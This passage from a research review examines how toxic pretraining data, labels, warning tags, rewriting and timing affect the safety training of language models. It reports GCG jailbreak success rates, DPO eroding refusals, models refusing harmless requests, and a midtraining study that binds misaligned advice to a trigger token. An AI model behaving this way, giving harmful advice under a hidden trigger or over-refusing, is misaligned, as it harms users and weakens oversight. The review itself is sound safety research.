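Mohri and colleagues also added random strings made from 10,000 invented words. Adding strings equal to 20% of the original sample, or about 17% of the new mixture, improved performance. They suggest that the strings either discouraged memorisation or happened to resemble real text, which also has short words separated by spaces.

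### Wrong labels and captions

In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024), Chen, Han and colleagues trained more than 50 diffusion models, which create a picture by starting from random static and removing it step by step, guided by a label or caption. The researchers mislabelled some pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and swapped captions between pictures in a second dataset. The share of errors was 0%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% or 20%.

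Almost every measure of quality and diversity improved and then worsened as the share of errors grew. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to "slight" corruption, which they define as 7.5% or less, rather than to a single best level. In one comparison, the model trained with 2.5% wrong labels had an FID of 8.98, against 10.12 for the clean model. FID is a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, and lower is better. At higher shares of errors, some measures were worse than at their peak but still better than the clean model's.

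The researchers also fine-tuned the finished models with ControlNet and T2I-Adapter, two methods that make a generator follow an outline or a map of regions. Models pretrained with slight corruption again produced better pictures, and heavier corruption reduced the benefit. But the scores measured the quality and variety of the pictures, not how closely they followed the outline or map, so they don't directly measure controllability.

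Chen and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model in which each class of pictures is a bell-shaped cloud of points. A generator trained on clean labels reproduces the spread of its training examples, which on average is slightly smaller than the true spread. Adding a little noise to the labels widens the generated cloud, bringing its spread closer to the true one, but too much noise makes the cloud too wide and moves its centre away from the true centre.

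In this model, the largest amount of noise proven to help is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pictures in a class, so having a hundred times as many pictures lowers the limit to a tenth. The proven benefit from a fixed amount of noise also shrinks as the number of pictures grows, so the effect should matter most when data are limited.

The benefit doesn't require errors in the data. In a separate comparison, the model trained on clean data had an FID of 9.44, and wrong labels lowered it to 8.44. Two standard methods of preventing overfitting, label smoothing and dropout, gave almost the same improvement, at 8.49 and 8.67. Adding small random changes to the model's internal representation of every label worked best, at 6.91. A developer can therefore improve a model more with a clean dataset and a better training method.

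For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a wrong caption is a false statement. Mohri and colleagues expect a model of any size to learn the wrong capital if it is repeatedly trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen". They think such errors are too rare in Common Crawl to do much damage. In a small check covering four exam subjects, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least twelve to one.

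### Comparing the peaks

The table compares these results with the 4chan experiment. For the quality filters, the "best share" is the amount of text removed or kept, because no study measured exactly how much poor text remained.

| Study | Type of data | Outcome measured | Best share | Shares tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 4chan posts | Toxicity after steering or DPO | 10–15% | 6 (5 tabulated for DPO) |
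| *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* | Pages with poor quality scores | Question answering | Worst 9% removed | 5 |
| Mohri and colleagues | Unfiltered web pages | Loss on curated text, in larger models after long training | Everything kept | 6 versions of the data |
| Ru and colleagues | Random tokens | Loss on clean text from the same source | 0% | 4 |
| Guo and colleagues | Random tokens | Loss on clean text | 0% | 4 |
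| Chen and colleagues | Wrong labels and captions | Quality and diversity of images | Above 0%, up to 7.5% | 7 |

The figures of 10%, 9% and 7.5% measure different things. The first is the share of tokens from one forum, the second is the share of a corpus that a filter deleted, and the third is the upper end of a range of labelling errors. Their similarity is not evidence that about a tenth of any dataset should be bad.

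Noise seems to help mainly when a model trains on the same data many times, perhaps because a little corruption makes repeated data harder to memorise. Ru and colleagues' models went through their corpus at least 19 times, and Chen and colleagues' ImageNet models trained on each picture about 70 times. In the shuffled-word experiment, the benefit appeared only after long training on a small sample. By contrast, Guo and colleagues' models, which got worse with every dose of noise, trained on less than two billion tokens from a corpus of well over 100 billion.

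That explanation wouldn't account for the 4chan result. C4 is several times larger than the 20.1 billion tokens that Li, Chen and colleagues took from it, so they didn't need to repeat any of it in training. Adding 4chan posts also didn't improve their models' predictions of web text. But the quality-filter results suggest caution about the 10% figure, because the best filter changed with model size and the amount of compute, and the 4chan experiment tested only one model size.

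## Why would a moderate share help and a large one hurt?

The main explanation for the benefit of toxic text is that a neural network represents rare concepts poorly. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its internal representation overlaps with those of other concepts, and an intervention can't suppress toxicity without disturbing them. More toxic text would make the concept more distinct and so easier to remove. Theory and small experiments support this account, but there is less evidence from full language models. The account explains only why the benefit rises. The later fall may not need a separate explanation, because if base toxicity keeps growing after the intervention has stopped improving, the remaining toxicity will go back up.

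### Superposition and entanglement

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, the further a point lies along the direction for French, the more clearly the text is in French. A space with M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to each other, far fewer than the concepts in ordinary text.

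*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can get around this limit by letting directions overlap, which it calls superposition. The overlap causes interference, so a measurement along one direction also picks up part of any overlapping concept that is present. Concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere, so superposition works best for rare concepts.

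Networks give common concepts more of the space. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a frequent concept meets interference in many training examples, so the same overlap adds more to the network's loss. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with five features in two dimensions. When all five were equally frequent, their directions formed a regular pentagon. When one feature was made more frequent, the others moved away from it, and when it was made rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution was to drop it and arrange the other four as two pairs of opposite directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found the same tendency in toy networks with a thousand or more features. The most frequent features ended up nearly at right angles to one another, while rarer ones overlapped more.

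Li and colleagues, who ran the 4chan experiment, turned this idea into a measure called entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j.

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The measure ignores the sign because opposite directions lie on the same line, so moving along one also moves along the other.

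Entanglement matters for steering because pushing a model's activations along one direction also pushes them along any direction that overlaps with it. If the directions for toxicity and informal English have a cosine similarity of 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from informal English. With a cosine similarity of 0.1, they would move only 0.1 units away from informal English.

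### Twelve features in four dimensions

Li and colleagues tested whether more data reduces entanglement, using transformers small enough to measure every feature. The training text came from three generators, each of which repeated the same four symbols in its own order. For example, one might repeat A, B, C, D and another A, C, B, D. Each generator had four distinct sequences, and the researchers treated each of the 12 sequences as a feature. The four-layer transformers had only four dimensions, so the 12 features had to overlap.

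Geometry sets a minimum for that overlap. For N directions in M dimensions, the squared overlaps, added up over every ordered pair, come to at least N(N − M)/M. With 12 features and 4 dimensions, the total is at least 24. There are 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, so the average squared overlap is at least 24/132, or about 0.18. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of that average, which is 0.43. This limit is the Welch bound, and its general form is

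√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)].

Twelve directions in four dimensions can't quite reach the bound because, as Liu and colleagues note, M dimensions allow at most M(M + 1)/2 directions to reach it with equal overlaps, which is 10 when M is 4. But twelve directions can be arranged with a largest overlap of 0.5. The 24 corners of the 24-cell, a regular four-dimensional solid, lie on 12 lines through its centre, and any two of those lines meet at 60 or 90 degrees.

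The trained transformers were far from this, with an average entanglement of about 0.8 for their common features. Li and colleagues then varied how much data one generator supplied, training ten transformers with different random seeds on each mixture. When that generator supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its data increased, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply and approached that of the common features.

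The result supports the claim that a rare feature becomes more distinct as its data grows, but the toy transformers were far more crowded than a language model. In four families of open language models, Liu and colleagues found that the average squared overlap between token directions in the output layer was roughly 1/M, where M is the number of dimensions. For a model with 1,024 dimensions, like those in the 4chan experiment, that implies a typical overlap of about 0.03. Entanglement is the largest overlap, so it would be higher, but probably only a few pairs of concepts would overlap that much.

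Li and colleagues concluded that 4chan text made toxicity less entangled in their language models, but they based this on probes, which measure something other than entanglement. They didn't measure entanglement itself in those models, where nobody knows how many features there are.

### A small gain in probe accuracy

To build the probes, Li and colleagues ran 8,960 ToxiGen statements through each model and recorded every attention head's activations at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear classifier on four-fifths of the statements to predict whether human raters had judged a statement toxic, and tested it on the rest. The classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 4chan text than in the clean model (p = 0.0002, 95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), or about 17 more correct answers per head out of 1,792.

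The p-value and the interval don't seem to come from the same standard test, because an interval this narrow would normally go with a far smaller p-value. The test also appears to treat attention heads as the sample, so it can show that the average head improved in these models, but not how much the result would vary across pretraining runs.

The gain in average accuracy looks far too small to explain the steering results. Weak steering removed about 12% of the clean model's toxicity on ToxiGen, but 67% of the toxicity of the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text. The average may understate the change that matters, though, because steering acted only on the 30 most accurate of the 384 heads, and the 4chan-trained model had more heads at the top of the accuracy range. Li and colleagues show this in a chart but don't report how much the best 30 improved.

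Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to how well steering will work. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for detecting and for changing truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected the concept wasn't the one that best changed it. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between the average activations of the two kinds of text. A small gain in detection could therefore accompany a large gain in steering or no gain at all.

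Another problem is that the probe comparison used the model with 25% 4chan text, not the 10% model, which responded best to steering. Recognition kept improving past 10%, so it may contribute to the rise in the inverted U, but it can't cause the decline.

The probes may also have detected something other than toxicity. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can detect anything that correlates with its label. In that study's small tests, seven ways of choosing a steering direction all changed the output, but none changed it as intended. The steering in the 4chan experiment did reduce toxicity, but its directions could still have partly represented a style or a subject.

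Li and colleagues trained more probes on online comments to see what the toxicity direction contained. For each model, they listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan-trained one, a difference that could easily be chance. The 4chan-trained model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", which are ordinary words unless the context makes them hostile. The clean model's list includes "Gay". In both models, the direction seems to mix abuse with the names of groups that abusive comments often target.

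### How much exposure a concept needs

Research on factual knowledge provides independent evidence that how often something appears in the training data affects how a model represents it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a person's mother. For each kind, they fitted a linear formula that approximates how the model gets from the subject to the answer. They then tested whether they could use the formula to change the model's answer, for example to make it say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet.

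The success of these edits correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training text. The average success rate passed 90% once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion weights) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter when in training the pairs reached that count.

The edits are closer to steering than probe accuracy is, because they change what a model writes. But the study covers only facts, and the researchers observed frequencies without changing them. There were also exceptions, such as matching stars to their constellations. OLMo-7B did this with 84% accuracy, although each pair had appeared together only about 21 times on average, but edits to those answers worked 44% of the time. A model can evidently learn something well enough to use it without representing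 it in a form that is easy to edit.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports a similar pattern for single words. In a toy network with 800 dimensions, a linear formula was enough to recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. But the directions for some words that tend to occur together overlapped in a way that helped the network recover them.

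If associations between toxic words followed a threshold like that of OLMo-1B, common insults would pass it long before 4chan text made up 10% of the mixture. At a share of 5%, the models saw about 1.06 billion 4chan tokens, so a pair of words that occurs once in every 265,000 of them would appear 4,000 times. At 10%, once in every 560,000 would be enough. A threshold could therefore explain why the first few per cent of toxic text help, but the improvement between 5% and 10% would have to come from rarer associations or from another cause. A threshold would also mean that the benefit levels off once most associations have passed it.

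### The part that alignment training plays

Post-training may also separate harmful behaviour from the rest of what a model does. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the weights required for models to comply with harmful requests. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the likelihood of a harmful answer. They then zeroed the weights with the largest effect, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

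Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers, even after the researchers had disabled the models' refusals. The models kept most of their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

This separation was much weaker in models without alignment training. Orgad and colleagues measured it in successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. After supervised fine-tuning, removing weights reduced harmful answers largely because the model could still refuse, and the effect collapsed when they disabled refusals. From the DPO stage onwards, the effect persisted even with refusals disabled.

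The 4chan experiment shows a similar contrast, with toxic pretraining data helping a great deal under DPO but only slightly under supervised fine-tuning. DPO may concentrate harmful generation in a small set of weights, perhaps more easily when pretraining has already produced a clear pattern to work on. This link is speculative because Orgad and colleagues studied compliance with harmful requests, not toxicity, and didn't vary the pretraining data. They also acknowledge that the effect of alignment is hard to separate from that of additional training in general. Running their pruning test on the 4chan-trained models before and after DPO would show whether toxic text makes the weights for harmful generation more separate from the rest.

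In their study, pruned models could still identify harmful requests and explain their dangers, so producing harmful text and recognising it depend on largely different weights. A model that recognises toxicity better may therefore be no easier to stop from producing it.

### Why the benefit falls again

As the rare features became more common in the toy transformers, their entanglement approached that of the other features, and nothing in the result suggests that it would later rise. But a short calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how toxicity after treatment can still fall and then rise as the share of toxic data grows.

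Let B(p) be the base model's toxicity when a share p of its pretraining text is toxic, and let R(p) be the fraction of that toxicity that an intervention removes. The toxicity that remains is

T(p) = B(p)[1 − R(p)].

As p increases, T changes at the rate T′ = B′(1 − R) − BR′, where a prime marks a rate of change. At the lowest point this rate is zero, which gives

B′/B = R′/(1 − R).

The left side is the proportional growth in base toxicity, and the right side is the proportional decline in the fraction of it that remains after the intervention. Adding toxic text helps while the right side is larger and hurts once it is smaller. If R rises quickly at first and then levels off, R′ falls towards zero, and so does the right side. If B keeps growing at a steady percentage rate, the right side must eventually fall below the left, and T then turns upwards even if the intervention never becomes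 less effective.

The published ToxiGen scores show both effects. As the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 10%, base toxicity increased by 20%, but the fraction of it that remained after weak steering fell from 88% to 33%. The steered model's toxicity therefore fell by more than half. Supervised fine-tuning also became more effective, removing 24% of toxicity instead of 5%, but this barely outweighed the increase in base toxicity, so the final score fell by only 4%.

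The DPO results suggest that R levels off. Li and colleagues give numerical values for base toxicity only at 0% and 10%, so the next table assumes that it rises linearly through those two points.

| Share of 4chan text | Removed by DPO: ToxiGen | Removed by DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 5% |
| 5% | 25% | 49% |
| 10% | 45% | 72% |
| 15% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% |

On this assumption, DPO removed about the same fraction of toxicity at toxic shares of 15% and 20%, and remaining toxicity rose because the base model was more toxic. Li and colleagues report that base toxicity on ToxiGen kept rising up to 20%. If it had stopped rising at 10%, the fraction removed would have dropped from 46% at 15% to 41% at 20%, and the downturn would need a different explanation.

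### Each intervention has its own best share

In the condition for the lowest point, the left side depends only on the base model but the right side depends on the intervention, so the same set of base models can have one best share for steering and another for DPO. If two interventions improve at the same rate R′, the one that leaves less toxicity behind has the higher best share, because 1 − R is smaller.

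A worked example shows how hard it is to locate the best share from a few measurements. Suppose that base toxicity grows by 1.8% for each percentage point of 4chan text, which matches the published ToxiGen scores at 0% and 10%. Suppose also that R approaches a ceiling according to

R(p) = Rₘ − (Rₘ − R₀)e^(−p/k),

where R₀ is the fraction removed from the clean model, Rₘ is the ceiling, and k sets how quickly R approaches it. For weak steering, this curve can match the published results at both shares with many different ceilings. With a ceiling of 68%, the best share is about 9%. With 70% it is 11%, and with 80% it is 20%. A modest difference in how well steering works at high shares would more than double the best share.

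The example also gives a prediction that doesn't match the data. If k were the same for every intervention, the best share on ToxiGen would be about 5% for supervised fine-tuning, 8% for DPO, 11% for weak steering and 18% for strong steering. The lowest scores in the experiment were at 15% for both fine-tuning and DPO, and at 10% for steering. Either the interventions improve at different speeds or these simple curves are wrong, although noise could explain some of the mismatch. The calculation shows that a peak is easy to produce, but it can't yet predict where the peak will be.

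### Other explanations for the downturn

In the calculation, the downturn comes from a stronger toxic prior, meaning the model becomes more likely to produce toxic text by default. Three other mechanisms could cause a downturn or add to it.

A large share of toxic text may hurt because a network has limited capacity. As toxicity takes up more space, it may crowd out other concepts, so that steering does more damage or works less well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure of how much space each feature gets. For directions of length one, a feature's capacity is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and its squared overlaps with all the other features. No feature can have a capacity above one dimension, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions.

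A single feature is unlikely to crowd out others in a language model. In the toy transformers, a feature with its own dimension took up a quarter of the space, but it would take up only about 0.1% of a layer with 1,024 dimensions and about 1.6% of a 64-dimensional attention head. Capacity could matter more if toxicity consists of many features. Training on the same mixtures at several widths would test whether capacity explains the effect. If it does, the peak should move to higher shares or disappear in wider models, because Liu and colleagues found that overlaps shrink as models get wider.

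Toxicity may consist of several features, such as separate directions for insults, threats and slurs. A model trained on more 4chan text would then learn more kinds of abuse, and steering along a single direction would miss some of them. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) offers some support. Its method allows for different forms of a concept, and it reduced toxicity more than a method that applies one transformation to all text, by up to 43% in relative terms.

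Other evidence counts against this explanation. DPO isn't restricted to one direction, yet toxicity after DPO also turned upwards. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights behind responses to malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, which suggests that these kinds of harmful output share a mechanism, at least after alignment training.

A test of this explanation could compare steering along one direction with steering along several. If the explanation is right, the advantage of using several should be larger at 20% 4chan text than at 10%. Counting toxic features directly would be less conclusive because sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, can split one feature into several, as Shi and colleagues describe.

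The remaining possibility is a change of style. Forum slang and toxicity tend to occur together in 4chan posts, and Elhage and colleagues found that networks sometimes merge features that occur together. They trained networks with two dimensions on three pairs of features, with the two features in each pair always appearing together. When each feature appeared in no more than about 5% of examples, all six had separate directions. As the features became more common, the two features in each pair merged, one pair after another, until all three pairs had merged at around 25%.

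This is a rare case in which superposition theory predicts that more data will make a feature less distinct. If toxicity merged with forum style in the same way, an intervention could no longer remove one without the other. However, these percentages resemble the 4chan shares only by coincidence, because all six features became more common together and shared only two dimensions.

To test for merging, researchers could apply the toxicity probes to toxic and harmless forum posts and to toxic and harmless formal prose. A probe that has learned toxicity should group the two toxic sets together, whereas one that has learned style should group the two sets of forum posts.

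| Explanation | What should happen beyond the best share | Measurement that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger toxic prior | Base toxicity rises while the fraction removed stays level | Toxicity before and after treatment at every share |
| Limited capacity | Unrelated concepts become more entangled | The same mixtures in models of several widths |
| Several toxic features | Steering along one direction removes a smaller fraction | Steering along one direction and along several, at 10% and 20% |
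| Change of style | The toxicity direction increasingly tracks forum style | Probes on toxic and harmless text in both styles |

Only the test of limited capacity requires pretraining new models. Li and colleagues could run the other three tests on the twelve models they already have.

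## Does it matter how and when the model sees the harmful text?

Two models trained on the same amount of harmful text can respond differently to safety training, depending on whether the harmful passages are labelled, whether an explanation or a refusal comes with them, and whether they appear early or late in training. The 10% figure from the 4chan experiment applies to unlabelled posts mixed with ordinary web text, and there is no evidence that it would hold under a different arrangement.

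### Labels

In 2023, two research groups had already tried to keep toxic text in pretraining without teaching models to imitate it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used conditional training. They scored every sentence in the corpus with Detoxify, an automated toxicity classifier, and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each one. The model then learned to predict the next token as usual, with the markers as part of the text. To get harmless output, they started each generation with the "good" marker.

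A little algebra shows why this weakens the link between the share of toxic text and the model's output. If a fraction q of the sentences is bad, ordinary pretraining teaches a model the mixture

p(x) = q · p(x | bad) + (1 − q) · p(x | good),

so it produces more toxic text as q grows. A model that has learned the two parts separately can generate from p(x | good) alone, and q drops out. In practice the share still matters somewhat, because the classifier mislabels some sentences and the model needs enough examples of each kind to learn the difference.

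The effect was large in small models. Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile and had each write 4,096 samples without a prompt. The ordinary model's average toxicity score was 0.0141, about 13 times the 0.0011 scored by the model trained on the same text with markers. Deleting the most toxic documents also worked well, but it made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage, while conditional training slightly improved that ability.

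Detoxify both labelled the training data and graded the output, so the test is partly circular. The markers also didn't make the models safe against a determined attacker. When another language model searched for prompts that drew out toxic replies, every model's scores were still rising after ten rounds, though the conditionally trained model's stayed far below the ordinary model's.

The markers worked better the earlier in training they first appeared. On a measure of leaked personal information, where lower is better, a model with markers throughout pretraining scored 0.0013. Models that received them only for the last half or the last tenth of training scored 0.0018 and 0.0023, respectively.

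*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) introduced MEDA and INST, the two labelling methods that Li, Chen and colleagues later used as baselines for their 4chan models. INST, which states in words whether a text is toxic, worked better and reduced the probability of toxic output by up to 61%. Accuracy on five standard language tasks held steady, and scores on four bias-detection tests rose by 1.3%. Filtering tends to weaken detection, so this gain is an advantage of labelling over filtering.

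### A tag that works as an alarm

Maini and colleagues used a single tag, which marks text as potentially unsafe. They inserted it at random positions making up 5% of the length of each harmful passage, so a harmful page of 2,000 tokens would contain about 100 copies. They never put it in safe text. Whenever the model has read part of a passage, the probability it assigns to the tag should therefore be roughly

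P(tag comes next) ≈ 0.05 × P(the passage is harmful).

The tag turns the model's ability to recognise harmful text into a number that a program can read at every step. Maini and colleagues built a decoding method, Safe Beam Search, around that number. Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished answers, called beams, extends each of them by a token at a time, and retains the most probable. The safe version adds a check:

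1. Extend every beam with each of its most likely next tokens.
2. For every extended text, compute how likely the tag is to come next.
3. Discard the half of the extended texts with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the most probable ones as the new beams, and repeat until the answer is complete.

This is slower than ordinary beam search because the network has to evaluate every extension, including those it discards. The check also only compares candidates with each other, so it discards half of them even when all are harmless and keeps half even when all are harmful. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, generation stops if the model produces the tag itself, and a developer can then substitute a standard refusal.

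In base models, the attack success rate was 44.1% after standard pretraining and 28.8% after safety pretraining, which included the rewritten pages and refusals. Safe Beam Search, a decoding method, lowered it further to 11.6%. After instruction tuning and fine-tuning on school mathematics, the three rates were 38.8%, 23.0% and 8.3%. Safe Beam Search therefore lowered the rate about as much as all the changes to the text did.

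Maini and colleagues also tested whether it was enough to add the tags during fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the tags were in pretraining and about 30% of the time when they were only in instruction tuning. They conclude that a model has to learn the association early for it to last.

The comparison probably overstates the importance of the tags' timing, because the 30% model had standard pretraining, whereas the 8% model apparently also benefited from the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. Comparing each model with its own starting point is fairer, and early tags still come out well ahead. Tags in pretraining reduced attack success by nearly two-thirds, from 23.0% to 8.3%, while tags in fine-tuning reduced it by roughly a quarter, from 38.8% to 30%.

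The density of the warning tags also mattered. Inserting them at 5% of positions gave a lower attack success rate than inserting them at 3% or 10%. Sparse tags give the model fewer chances to learn the association, while dense tags break up the passage they are meant to mark. Three settings are only weak evidence that an intermediate density is best. The result also concerns the number of tags per harmful page, not how many harmful pages to include.

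### Rewriting the abuse away

Another option is to rewrite the harmful text. *Generative Data Refinement* treats this as finding the smallest edit that makes a text acceptable. Rewriting a sample of 4chan exchanges with Gemini Pro 1.5 lowered their mean Perspective toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13. Conversations that the same model wrote from scratch scored 0.14, so by this measure there was little toxicity left to remove.

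The rewriting seems to have preserved most of the useful information. While rewriting, Gemini also turned facts in the posts into quiz questions. A smaller Gemini model fine-tuned on the rewritten posts answered 92% of 5,000 sampled questions correctly, more than before fine-tuning. The quiz is an easy test, though, because the model that did the rewriting also chose the questions, so a fact it overlooked in a post would be missing from the quiz as well.

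Some of the forum's style survived too. When asked to pick out replies written by a language model, Gemini missed 31% of those from the fine-tuned model, compared with 4% from the original one. The rewritten posts were also about as varied as the originals, and much more varied than the invented conversations. This makes them a better control for the 4chan experiment than they first appear, since they keep part of the style while losing most of the abuse. But rewriting a corpus takes a lot of computing, in the worst case about a third as much as training a model on it.

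The researchers used this text for fine-tuning, not pretraining, and didn't test whether the resulting model was easier to make safe. There is reason to doubt that it would be. Maini and colleagues made models more resistant to attack with rewritten pages, but they had asked for rewrites that explain why the original was harmful. A model trained on such pages learns that the subject is dangerous and what a careful response looks like. *Generative Data Refinement* removes the insult and leaves no sign that there was one. If models respond better to safety training because they have learned to recognise abuse, removing the abuse without a trace should eliminate that benefit.

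### When the safety material starts

Developers can also keep the text the same and change when the model sees it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested this by training models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. The models started on text that had been filtered to remove everything unsafe, then switched to a mixture that included rewritten harmful pages, refusals and, in one set of runs, tagged harmful text. They switched after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or at 0%, which meant training on the mixture from the start. Another model trained only on the safe text.

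The table shows which starting point gave the safest model. Ordinary decoding here means sampling each token from the ten most likely. GCG is the automated jailbreak search that Li, Chen and colleagues used on their 4chan models.

| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
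| Jailbreaks found with GCG | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary decoding, a short period of filtered text before the safety material helped. The researchers suggest that a model first needs a stable grasp of language and facts, and that it learns only shallow rules from safety material introduced too early. Safe Beam Search relies on the model reliably linking the tag to harmful text, which would explain why it usually did best when the model had all of pretraining to learn that link. The jailbreak results don't fit this explanation, because later starts also did better there with Safe Beam Search.

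An early start had a modest effect on helpfulness. It made models refuse slightly fewer harmless requests under ordinary decoding and a few more with Safe Beam Search, although the answers they gave with Safe Beam Search were more often useful.

The probe results resemble those from the 4chan models. The earlier the safety material started, the more cleanly a linear probe could separate safe from harmful text in the model's last layer, especially when the material included tags. The model with the cleanest separation was not the safest under ordinary decoding, but it did best when the decoding method used the separation directly.

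The later the switch to the new mixture, the less safety material a model was trained on. A switch at 20% leaves 480 billion tokens of the new mixture, and a switch at 60% leaves 240 billion. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that models with more safety material weren't consistently safer, and infer that timing matters apart from quantity. That inference holds only if more material always helps. If the benefit peaks and then falls, quantity alone could produce the best result at 20% or 60%. Separating the two effects would require giving every model the same amount of safety material and changing only when it appears in training.

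### What comes last

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran that kind of test at the end of pretraining in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of an Olmo 2 model with a billion weights, partly trained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source: two kinds of filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic textbooks, writing about values and AI principles, or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. Finally, they gave all six copies the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO.

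After fine-tuning, the copies were nearly indistinguishable, and the safety-text model refused no more harmful requests than the web-text model. DPO then lowered the web-text model's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text model's by 24.0, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

DPO weakened safety here because the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which rewards helpful answers. Li, Chen and colleagues used the same collection, and it made their 4chan-trained models much less toxic. A single intervention can therefore reduce one kind of unwanted output while encouraging another, and the best pretraining mixture may differ for the two.

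Lu and colleagues next trained two models on both web text and safety text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell during DPO, so a smaller number is better.

| Harmful requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The two models were trained on the same text in the same proportions, but the one that got the safety text last lost 21 points on average, while the other lost 36. This is the clearest demonstration so far that the order of pretraining text can change how a model responds to later training. It also fits the finding in *Alignment Pretraining* that documents about misbehaving AI did the most harm when they came late.

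The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. They trained the models to find greatest common divisors, and both learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and by 6.1 points in the safety-text model. Pythia, a second family of models, showed a difference in the same direction.

The kind of safety text mattered as well. Text about values and AI principles gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. Showing the model harmful requests and bad answers together with criticism of them seems to have helped, and Maini and colleagues put similar material into their rewritten pages.

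The protection shrank quickly as the last 500 million tokens became smaller relative to earlier training. It was 9.1 points when they amounted to about 1% of earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1% (with a standard deviation of 4.5 between repeats), and about half a point at 0.01%. For a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion tokens, far more than the 219 million distinct tokens of safety text the researchers had collected. Protection grew with the dose over this range, with no sign of a peak below 1%.

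The order of the text clearly changed how often the models refused, but any gain in safety was small. The two models' answers differed little in harmfulness when rated by a classifier. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on four ability tests.

### More of a helpful ingredient

Outside the 4chan experiment, the clearest peak in how well a language model withstands later training comes from text about misbehaving AI. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used a base model with 120 billion weights, around a hundred times larger than the 4chan models. Between pretraining and post-training, a stage known as midtraining, they trained it on synthetic documents about AI systems with a "quarantine" mode. The AI in these documents behaves well except in that mode, where it misbehaves, for example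 by dismissing the symptoms of a heart attack. The mode's name was a token the model had never seen, so everything it learned about the token came from these documents.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode. Such training normally causes emergent misalignment, as it did in *Alignment Pretraining*. They hoped the model would associate the bad advice with the quarantine token and behave normally when the token was absent. The idea resembles Korbak and colleagues' "bad" marker, but the quarantine token also has to confine bad behaviour that the model learns later.

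It partly worked. Without the token, the model gave misaligned answers to new requests for advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no midtraining. On six broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%.

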